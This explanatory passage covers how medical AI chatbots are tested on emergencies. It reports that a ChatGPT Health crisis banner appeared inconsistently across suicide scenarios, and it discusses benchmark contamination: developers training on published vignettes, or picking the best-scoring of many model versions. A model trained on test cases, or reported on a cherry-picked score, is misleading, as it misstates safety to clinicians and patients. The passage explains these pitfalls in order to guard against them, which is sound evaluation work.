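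The ChatGPT Health researchers almost missed such a failure. The product can show a banner with a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms, but in none when it also contained normal laboratory results. A reviewer asked for more cases, so the researchers tested seven suicide scenarios in two versions each. The banner never appeared for 10 of the 14 versions, including most of those in which the patient had thought of a method. If the researchers had tested only the original scenario, the laboratory results would have looked like the cause. The larger set showed that the banner was unreliable across scenarios, and the researchers found no consistent link with laboratory results or severity.

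Testers can search real conversations, safety reports and disagreements between expert reviewers for types of failure the test set lacks, then add cases that cover them. The new cases need their own weights. Otherwise, adding 50 variations of a rare failure will raise the overall miss rate even though the AI hasn't changed.

### When developers train on the test

Ramaswamy and colleagues published their vignettes so that others could repeat the test, which allowed Fraile Navarro and colleagues to run it on other models. But a developer could also train a model to answer those vignettes correctly without improving its advice on other emergencies, which would make the test useless.

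A developer can get a misleading result without training on the test cases if it tests many versions of an AI and chooses the one with the best score. Suppose it tests 20 versions on 29 emergencies, and every version has a true miss rate of 10%. Each version has a 4.7% chance of a perfect score, so the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 62% if their results are independent. Versions of the same model usually make similar mistakes, which lowers that chance, but the developer should still test the chosen version on new cases.

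The CARE-Bench team releases about half of its final test only to researchers who request access and agree not to distribute it. If a model does much better on the public half than on the restricted half, its developer may have trained on the public cases. This comparison can reveal only a large difference, because each half has about 25 messages that call for urgent care. If a model missed 10% of the urgent messages in the public half, it would have to miss about 42% of those in the restricted half for testers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even assuming the messages are independent.
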